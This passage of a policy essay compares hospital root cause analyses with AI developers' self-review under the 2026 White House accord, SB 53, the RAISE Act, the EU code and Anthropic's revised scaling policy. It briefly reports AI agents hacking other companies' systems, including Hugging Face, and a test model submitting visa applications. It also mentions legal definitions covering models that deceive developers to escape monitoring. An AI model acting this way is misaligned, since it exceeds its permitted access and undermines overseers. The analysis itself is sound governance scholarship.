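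3. *Identify the root causes.* They ask why the X-ray missed part of the abdomen, and find that the surgeon and the radiologist had not agreed on what it should cover.
4. *Recommend remedies.* The hospital's team proposed that the surgeon and the radiologist plan the imaging together.

A typical team at this hospital had six to eight members, including a quality officer and senior doctors and nurses from the departments involved. It met once or twice and finished within 30 to 60 days of the accident. It chose one of four verdicts, ranging from "standard of care met, no action needed" to a failure by the system or an individual.

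### How researchers grade a remedy

Many researchers use a scale that the US Department of Veterans Affairs developed for its hospitals. According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *Action hierarchy tool*, the scale is based on the idea that remedies aimed at human error, such as training, are generally weaker than remedies that change the system people work in. A tired nurse can forget her training, but can't connect a tube to a socket it doesn't fit. The examples below come from a version of the scale published by Safer Care Victoria (2025), the state's patient-safety agency.

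| Grade | Typical remedies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Training, warnings, double checks, new policies | Remind staff to check drips every two hours |
| Intermediate | Checklists, extra staff, software alerts, practice in a simulator | Store medicines that look alike in different places |
| Strong | Physical redesign, equipment that allows only the correct action, simpler processes, visible involvement by leaders | Buy tubing that connects only the right way |

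Sponges with electronic tags, which a scanner can find before the surgeon closes the wound, would probably count as a strong remedy, while planning an X-ray together would not. Weak remedies and most intermediate ones are procedural changes. Strong ones more often cost money or force people to work differently, which brings them closer to a change of conduct. But a grade is only a prediction of whether a remedy will work, so even a strong remedy is not in itself a change of outcome.

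### What the reports recommend

Of the 302 analyses that Kellogg and colleagues studied, only 106 proposed any remedy. The hospital closed the rest, nearly two-thirds, as needing no action. Some of those verdicts were surely right, because patients can suffer complications even when everyone does their job well. But the teams that reached them included leaders of the departments under review. Some teams that did propose remedies also defended existing practice. After another lost sponge, one team concluded that "our counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence" and recommended reminding staff of the policy.

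The 106 analyses contained 499 proposed remedies. Training and process changes each made up 20%, and reminders of existing policy made up 15%. Changes to the physical environment or to computer systems made up about 9%.

Larger studies that use the Veterans Affairs scale, or versions of it, give similar results. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) graded every remedy in 227 reports from Victoria's public hospitals. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) sampled 300 reports from Victoria, New South Wales and Queensland. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) combined eleven studies from five countries and Hong Kong, including those by Hibbert and Kellogg. Safer Care Victoria also publishes yearly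 figures.

| Source | Reports | Remedies | Strong | Intermediate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbert and colleagues, 2010–15 | 227 | 1,137 | 8% | 44% | 48% |
| Safer Care Victoria, 2021–22 | Not given | 1,149 | 15% | 44% | 41% |
| Safer Care Victoria, 2023–24 | Not given | 758 so far | 12% | 38% | 50% |
| Bowditch and colleagues, 2022–23 | 300 | 1,006 | 6% | 51% | 43% |
| Lea and colleagues, several countries | About 2,800 | 3,262 that fitted the scale | 7% | 28% | 65% |

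The line between weak and intermediate recommendations is unreliable. Writing a new policy counts as weak, but revising an old one usually counts as intermediate, and it's hard to see why a revision should work better. If Bowditch and colleagues had graded policy revisions as weak, the weak share in their study would have risen from 43% to 62%.

The low share of strong remedies is a firmer finding, and it may even overstate how many are strong, because that grade includes softer measures such as involvement by leaders. Of the 3,262 remedies that Lea and colleagues could grade, only 16 (about one in 200) were devices or designs that force the user to act correctly. They also found 656 recommendations too vague to classify.

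Most reports contain no strong remedy. Hibbert and colleagues found none in 72% of reports, and Bowditch and colleagues found none in 80%. In Victoria, the share of remedies that were specific, measurable and had a deadline rose from 61% to 85% between 2021–22 and 2023–24, but the share graded weak also rose, from 41% to 50%. In 2023–24 the most common type of recommendation was to carry out a further review and develop an action plan.

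### Whether the remedies were carried out, and whether they worked

Hospitals seem to carry out most of what they recommend. In Victoria, they said they had finished 70% of the recommended actions from 2022–23 within a year of reporting the accident. Another 20% were still in progress, and they had abandoned 7%. The hospitals supply these figures themselves, and a finished training course is weak evidence that patients are safer.

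The Joint Commission's *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions* require a hospital to measure whether it carried out a remedy, whether the remedy worked, or both, so a hospital can comply without measuring the result. Lea and colleagues found one study in which local managers rated 277 completed remedies. The managers thought 84% had made things better and none had made things worse, which is encouraging, but they were judging their own work.

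There is little evidence on whether accidents recur after an investigation. None of the eleven studies that Lea and colleagues reviewed reported recurrence comprehensively, although in most of them the stated reason for investigating was to prevent it. At the hospital that Kellogg and colleagues studied, surgeons left objects inside patients 25 times in eight years, and each case led to an analysis. The analyses didn't eliminate the problem, but they may have reduced it. With only about three cases a year, a modest fall is hard to distinguish from luck.

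Safer Care Victoria describes a clearer example at Monash Health, a large hospital group in Victoria. Over four and a half years, nine of its patients suffered lasting harm because staff were slow to recognise or treat pressure on the spinal cord. The hospital had carried out every recommendation from its earlier reviews of such cases, but they kept occurring. Staff had written the recommended procedure, but it was long and complicated, and clinicians had not made it part of their routine. Several of the other recommendations were for training. In seven of the nine cases imaging was late, mainly because the process for ordering the right kind of scan was unclear and doctors first ordered the wrong one.

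Monash discovered this itself in 2024, when it reviewed the nine cases together. Each earlier review had tailored its remedies to one patient. Evidently, a self-review can reveal that previous self-reviews failed, provided the reviewers are asked to compare them.

Hospitals also fail to record many accidents. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reported in *Hospitals did not capture half of patient harm events* (2025) that hospitals often defined harm too narrowly. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the inspectors had enough information to see what followed 48 of the recorded events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of them and made changes after 11. If those 48 were typical, and hospitals recorded about half of all harm, about 11 in every 100 cases of harm led to any change. The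 sample included less serious accidents, which hospitals investigate less often.

### Why strong remedies are rare

One explanation is lack of time. Lea and colleagues found that investigators spent between 3 and 90 hours on a case. But deadlines can't be the whole problem, because hospitals often miss them. Victoria allows 50 working days for a review by a single hospital, but in 2023–24 these reviews took an average of 76.

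Investigators also tend to look where they will find individual mistakes. Bowditch and colleagues note that most investigators are clinicians with little training in how equipment and working conditions lead to error. These investigators rely on interviews and documents, and seldom watch staff do the job. Nearly half of the causes they identified concerned the people involved, and in 32 of the 300 reports they identified no other kind of cause, although they said in almost every report that they were examining the whole system.

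Anger can push an investigation the same way. AHRQ PSNet's *Root cause analysis gone wrong* describes a patient who lost a transplanted kidney after an error. The surgeon complained furiously about the staff's "incompetence", and the safety officer struggled to keep the investigation on track.

In 2020 England's health service began replacing root cause analysis with approaches that examine how the parts of a system interact, and that let hospitals investigate fewer accidents in more depth. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared seven reports from before the change with seven from after it at one mental health organisation. The average quality score rose from 1.1 to 1.7 out of 2, and investigators involved families much more. But most remedies were still administrative. Six of the 57 earlier remedies changed buildings, staffing or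 how the organisation bought services, and none of the 136 later ones did. Nothing in the fourteen reports suggests that the new method made remedies stronger, though the sample is too small to show that it made them weaker.

More independence doesn't seem to be enough either. In 2023–24, 98% of Victoria's review panels had a member from outside the hospital. England has a national investigator, independent of the hospitals, which mostly addresses its recommendations to national bodies. *From safety science to operational reality* (Peerally, Sutton and colleagues, 2026) graded 39 of its recommendations from 2021 and 2022 and found 36 weak, three intermediate and none strong. The comparison with hospitals is a little unfair, because a national body may properly respond with guidance that hospitals then turn into stronger local measures. But the investigators admitted softening recommendations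 that recipients called unachievable. They could publish the recipients' replies but couldn't compel anyone to act. One recipient said recommendations had "ended up in the bin" if they fell outside its existing plans.

This suggests that a lack of authority is an important cause. A hospital's investigators can usually arrange a training session themselves, but they need someone else's budget to rebuild a ward or hire more nurses. Bowditch and colleagues cite research in which investigators doubted that managers would carry out their recommendations, and managers struggled to endorse remedies they couldn't afford. A sensible investigator might then recommend only what the hospital is likely to approve. The result resembles the pattern Argyris described, in which an organisation corrects its methods without questioning its goals, but it can occur even when nobody is reluctant to ask hard questions.

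Most hospital reviews recommend training and a new policy, so when an AI developer's review does the same, the recommendations alone aren't evidence of bad faith. Developers have an advantage over hospitals because they write their own software. A system that blocks a model's release until the safety results are on file would be a strong remedy on this scale, and it would cost far less than rebuilding a ward.

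### When a weak remedy is the right one

Some researchers think the scale itself is at fault. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* reports that clinical teams who looked for hazards before anyone was hurt also chose mostly weak remedies, which makes fear or haste after an accident a less likely explanation. Either hospitals are generally poor at designing remedies, or a scale borrowed from other industries doesn't suit medicine. According to the paper, "training" can also mean anything from a lecture to a realistic group simulation, and the scale ignores how well people design and deliver a remedy. Victoria's version partly addresses this by grading regular simulation training as intermediate.

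Lea and colleagues add that there is very little evidence that the grades predict what works in hospitals. If a nurse misused a pump because nobody had shown them how it worked, training is the obvious remedy. A strong remedy can also create new dangers. For example, a device that blocks wrong doses may block an unusual dose that a patient urgently needs.

Even so, the Monash case suggests that weak remedies often fail when hospitals rely on them alone. The Joint Commission similarly says that training and new policies are often necessary but unlikely to be enough by themselves. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Action Hierarchy Tool* therefore recommends at least one strong or intermediate remedy for every analysis. About three-quarters of the reports Bowditch and colleagues read would meet that standard, though in some the qualifying remedy was probably a plan to review a policy.

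## Rules and pledges that require AI developers to review themselves

Frontier AI developers used to decide for themselves whether to review their own conduct, but governments have begun to require it. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. In the European Union, developers can meet their duties under the AI Act by following a code of practice, which has a chapter on safety. Six companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

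| Instrument | What the developer examines | Who sees the result | Who checks it | If it is false or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Whether its controls on dangerous abilities and unintended access work | A committee of its own board | An auditor it hires | No penalty |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks from its models, including those it uses only internally | The public sees the framework and a report on each new model. A state office receives incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Nobody routinely, though the Attorney General can sue | Up to $1m per violation |
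| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | The public and a new state office | The new office | Up to $1m, then up to $3m for later violations |
| EU code, safety chapter | Large-scale risks from its models, and whether it has followed its own framework | The EU's AI Office, with summaries for the public where needed | Outside evaluators, with exceptions, and the AI Office | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

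### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the two-page accord on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently hacked into other companies' systems. In a poll that month, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

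Each company made four commitments, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes from the text:

1. *Internal controls.* The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It also ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
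2. *An internal team.* Staff check that those controls are working and that any problems get fixed.
3. *An external auditor or evaluator.* An independent outsider assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. *A board committee.* Independent directors receive reports from everyone above and see that problems are dealt with.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and expected the companies to police one another because their businesses were at stake (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

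The pledge had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board committee is weaker, as the companies only "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January to review compliance, in the words of the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

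These changes are all procedural, and a company could meet every deadline without delaying or withdrawing a model. The auditor may start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, and the phrase "internal standards" suggests that each company will write its own. The promise that models will not hack other systems is the most valuable part of the accord because it concerns outcomes, but nobody has said how to measure compliance.

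Some of the steps were not new either, since companies were already taking them in some form or had promised to, according to CP24's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Anthropic, for example, already had METR examining parts of its risk reports. Hiring an auditor might therefore be a real change for some signatories but only repeat an existing practice or promise for others.

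The third commitment has the same weakness as PwC's assessments of Facebook, because controls can operate as intended and still be badly chosen. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then assess them. It could also agree to a scope that leaves out the largest risks, and customers might still read its favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may perform them, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

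### The task force behind it

The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that oversees the accord. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, partly on "model control and accountability".

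The task force first acted after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited by Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs. One of its vice-chairs is to build a system for developers to alert the government early to breaches and hacks, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, so the warning carries no stated penalty, although the government buys AI and has other ways to put pressure on a company.

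The government's technical experts work at a centre in the Commerce Department that is meant to be independent. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. A developer's test results could become politically sensitive, and evaluators who answer to politicians may find it harder to publish unwelcome findings.

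### California: a company's own promises become enforceable

The California Legislature's *SB 53* covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and places the heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500m. These large developers must write, implement and publish a safety framework, and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons for the change within 30 days.

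A large developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its assessment of catastrophic risk and how far outsiders were involved. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1bn of damage. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, since these can do damage before customers use them. It must do so every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

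The company decides most of what goes into its framework, and the state can then penalise it for not following that framework. This is close to the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, except that no agency approves the rules or sends them back. The law does not require a framework to include any conditions for stopping training, and a developer that promises to stop under specified conditions takes on a legal risk that a developer with a vaguer promise avoids. The law may therefore make companies keep their promises but also promise less.

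The law doesn't require outside audits. An earlier draft would have required them yearly from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. A company's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess risks, but the company decides how much to use them. The law partly compensates by protecting employees who report serious dangers and by restricting what companies can hide. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the original for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

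SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that invents test results would break the law, but one that sincerely reads ambiguous results in its own favour probably wouldn't. Experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that this kind of sincere bias may be common.

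Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident covers only deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or by loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. If a model broke into a website during a test and hurt nobody, the developer might not have to report it.

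From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. These summaries could start the public record of AI harm that has been missing. But the figures will be aggregated and anonymous, so researchers won't be able to compare developers as King and Lenox compared chemical companies.

### What a $1m penalty can do

The Attorney General enforces SB 53 through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025), which the law caps at $1m per violation. A $1m penalty is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

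In the earlier example, a review cost $1m and the chance that a fault existed was 0.4. Suppose the only penalty for the fault were the statutory $1m for a single violation. Even if outsiders were certain to find the fault, the company would expect to lose only $0.4m by not looking, so it would never pay for the review. Several violations, a lawsuit or lost customers could raise the expected loss.

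The same amount can still be enough to punish a missing review, since the company in the original example saved only $0.68m by skipping one. California can also easily see whether a company has published a framework or a model report, though not how serious the work behind it was.

### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The legislature had passed maximum fines of $10m for a first violation and $30m for later ones, and the agreed version cut these to $1m and $3m. Two remaining differences from SB 53 may matter for self-review. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will assess large developers and publish yearly reports. This specialist office could learn to recognise shallow reviews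 if it can hire people who understand the work.

The European code has more detailed rules for how a company reviews itself. It applies to the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Signatories must review their framework at least once a year after releasing such a model. The review must cover any times the company did not follow the framework, the reasons, and its plans to correct the failures. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can read the framework without redactions.

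The code also requires companies to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched properly and failed to find suitable evaluators. The second exception is understandable because model evaluation is a young profession, but companies may need it most often for the newest dangers, which few outsiders know how to test.

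Unlike SB 53, the code allows a signatory to continue developing or selling a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, the signatory must take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model. This could change companies' conduct, but each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a lenient one could follow the code faithfully without ever stopping development or sales.

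Signing the EU's code of practice is optional. In July 2025 Meta announced that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with the AI Act and must show in some other way that they do. The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers until August 2026. For a company with worldwide turnover of $10bn, the maximum fine is $300m. The Commission can also demand documents and test a model itself, and it can fine a company that supplies misleading information or refuses access.

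### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, no fine seems to have been publicly announced under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, although campaigners had accused developers of breaching their published frameworks. The RAISE Act's duties had not begun, and the accord's first deadline was still weeks away. The laws are too new for the lack of fines to show that they are ineffective, especially in Europe, where the power to fine was four months old. Nor does the lack of fines show that companies are complying, because much of the relevant evidence is in confidential reports.

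Private litigants have moved faster. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a class action against OpenAI over an incident in which its AI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs rely on a California law against unauthorised computer access. Lawsuits like this raise the expected cost of a fault without requiring a new safety rule. They can also discourage a company from writing down what it finds, as Arlen warned.

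### The case for starting with voluntary steps

The accord's supporters can point to its speed. The companies have agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, whereas the European Commission first gained the power to fine the developers of these models more than five years after it proposed the AI Act in 2021. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that a congressional task force's AI principles, published in December 2024, were obsolete because the technology had changed. A detailed statute written then might have required tests that newer models pass easily, or overlooked the danger that a model would leave its test environment and hack a real company.

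Governments also lack people who can examine these systems. Trump told reporters that outsiders find it very hard to inspect such complex models. The accord lets companies pay for expertise that the state doesn't have and different auditors try different methods before a law requires one of them. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California quoted by CP24, thinks this freedom helps companies improve safety as well as capability. Coglianese and Lazer made a similar argument for letting companies plan for themselves where technology changes quickly.

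Governments can also learn from voluntary steps. California's legislators could see what a workable safety framework looked like before they required one. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start. Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to keep a promise made without an explicit threat, which is mildly encouraging. But those facilities did better when regulators watched closely, and it's not yet clear who will watch the accord's signatories.

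### The case against

Critics reply that the companies that most need a check have the least reason to choose a strict one. Under the accord, a company that hires a demanding auditor bears the cost and embarrassment, while a competitor with a lenient auditor can report that it has met the same commitment. Researchers found little sign that Responsible Care reduced pollution, even after it added outside certification. The accord adds a board committee, which might help if its members will overrule a chief executive, but directors owe their duties mainly to the company.

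Competition makes this harder. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told reporters that reducing AI's harms requires legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers. If an auditor says a model needs two more months of testing, but a competitor is about to release a similar one, the company has a strong reason to release its model anyway, and nothing in the accord would stop it. Duball also cites a report in *The New York Times* that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face hack. If that is right, a new internal team will do little good unless managers have to act on its warnings.

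The shortage of expertise also weakens the voluntary approach. A government that can't examine a model will struggle to tell a good auditor from a bad one, which was Krawiec's objection to relying on compliance programmes. It could learn to do this by requiring auditors to publish their scope and methods, or by repeating some of their tests, but the accord provides for neither.

Voluntary steps could lead to better laws or take their place, depending on what legislators do next. The accord anticipates possible legislation, but Trump opposes a federal AI law, and Congress has tried to override state ones. If companies used the accord to persuade Congress to override SB 53 without passing an equivalent federal law, they would replace enforceable duties with unenforceable ones. The better outcome for the accord's supporters would be a law that keeps the auditors and directors, sets minimum standards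 for their independence, and gives someone outside the company the power to act on what they find.

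## Studies of AI developers' safety promises and how they are revised

California can now penalise a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, so it matters what developers promise. Researchers have scored frameworks and other safety pledges, and have compared old versions with new ones. The comparisons help to show whether companies change their practice to match their promises or rewrite the promises to fit what they already do, a question that theory left open.

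### The 2023 pledges to the White House

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024.

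The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%) and Apple lowest (13%). Companies did worst on the security of their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish information, and a company that guards its model weights well has good reason not to explain how. Some signatories develop few models of their own, so they had little to guard. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

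High scores are also ambiguous, because a company may already have been doing what it later promised. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, perhaps six months after making it. Such reports could also show what the companies would have done without the commitments.

### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn from how older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, scored lowest, with 8%.

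These scores are low partly because the frameworks were judged against industries that have had decades to develop their methods. Comparing developers with one another is fairer. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so developers could promise much more by adopting practices already in one another's frameworks. The gap was widest for governance, where the best existing practices would earn 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

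Developers' safety commitments were often worded too loosely to test. Most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important steps, including pausing development. A developer that promises only to consider a pause can keep its word without ever pausing. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened between versions. Unless a developer logs and explains its changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is making a sensible correction or backing away from a promise.

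### Indexes that score developers repeatedly

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, such as where the training data came from. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. The researchers relied on public information for the first edition but asked developers to submit reports for the second, and the developers disclosed a good deal that had never been public. Much of the rise therefore came from the scoring exercise, which suggests that outside scrutiny can change what companies disclose. The later fall is harder to interpret because the researchers had added companies and changed some of the questions.

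The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, from safety testing to the treatment of whistleblowers. They relied mostly on public evidence up to 3 June, plus a survey that five companies answered. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

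The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), which NPR Illinois republished, reported on the same index in July, so it is not separate evidence.

The grades depend a good deal on who gave them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing about policy. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers that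 release their model weights and let customers add their own safety controls. The finding about pause promises is more reliable than the grades because anybody can compare the old and new texts.

The index also overlaps with the study of twelve frameworks, because the Future of Life Institute graded frameworks using indicators and evidence from SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and colleagues worked. Even so, Anthropic's framework scored 34% in the study and a B− in the index. Anthropic had rewritten the framework in between, but the index's reviewers criticised the rewrite, so the difference probably comes more from the graders than from changes to the framework.

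### What a score says about practice

Scores for safety frameworks measure the written text. Stelling and colleagues gave credit when a framework contained a commitment, and acknowledged that what a company writes may not reflect what it does. A careful company that publishes little can therefore score worse than a careless one with good writers. A developer with a median score could quickly triple it by copying the best passages from its competitors' frameworks. Krawiec made the same criticism of corporate compliance programmes, whose outward signs are easy to buy.

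Scores are more useful for identifying promises that nobody could check. If experts who read a framework closely can't say what would count as breaking it, a court will also struggle to decide whether a developer has broken it.

Reviewers who look beyond a company's documents can find gaps between policy and practice that the documents alone would not show. The Future of Life Institute's panel thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it and for other attempts to suppress dissent. The panel still had to assume that companies' official reports were true, because it could not check them.

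### Anthropic's early revisions

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023 and keeps a public log of changes, which makes its policy the easiest to track. Under the policy's original "if-then" rules, if a model reached a certain level of ability, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place or stop.

Anthropic's October 2024 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) tightened some rules and loosened others. It added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research, but loosened the rule for models able to copy themselves and operate on their own. That ability had automatically triggered stricter safeguards, but now triggered more testing and faster work on preparing them. Anthropic explained that it no longer thought the original threshold was dangerous enough to need those safeguards. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical comparison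 of the two versions, adds that the old one dealt with models that might copy themselves out of the company's computers, while the new one dealt only with theft.

The same revision widened an exception that let Anthropic relax its safeguards. According to GovAI, the original policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. From October 2024, Anthropic could do so if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

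In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves its security standard had to stop. The list had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and now it excluded all sophisticated insiders. The company called this a minor revision, but it made the standard easier to meet in the same month the standard first took effect.

### What version 3.0 changed

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic still promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise and reorganised the rest of the policy.

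| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping development or release | Stop if safeguards can't keep risk acceptable, with an exception for careless competitors | Delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors | Weaker |
| Protecting weights from hostile states | Required at higher levels of ability, though never clearly defined | Recommended for the whole industry | Weaker |
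| AI that automates AI research | A written safety argument once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold, with the safety argument only recommended | Weaker |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Not covered | Narrower |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required, subject to the exception | Required whatever competitors do | Slightly stronger |
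| Sabotage by AI models | No separate category | A category of its own | Broader |
| Public assessment of overall risk | Not required | A risk report every three to six months | Stronger |
| A competitor's better safeguards | No commitment | A significant effort to match them if the cost is similar | Stronger |

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then wait until it can too. Neither situation applies in a close race with even one careless competitor. Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should, but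 it has not committed to doing so.

The new policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that the company describes as ambitious but not binding. By early April Anthropic had reported meeting two of them by launching a set of experimental security projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both are procedural changes, and launching a project is much easier than making it work. Anthropic then replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves, which will be a better test.

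### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the cautious developer will lose its ability to do safety research. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused.

Anthropic also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the test results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models also become available before such trials finish. A company that is unsure whether its models have crossed a threshold will find it hard to persuade governments or competitors to act.

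Some of the old requirements may have been impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers grew, but concluded that American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth instead.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason for it. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports his account of enormous pressure inside Anthropic to declare that its models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. Under the old policy, an honest finding that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced a ruinous pause, while continued uncertainty carried no penalty. Arlen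 had described the same problem in companies that monitor their staff for crime.

If that is right, removing the threat of a pause should make Anthropic's risk reports more candid. The August 2026 report fits this prediction because it gives a higher estimate of risk and lists lapses, though the company might have been as candid under the old rules. The change also means that a bad finding no longer carries the threat of a pause, so a candid report may not change what the company does.

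### The objections

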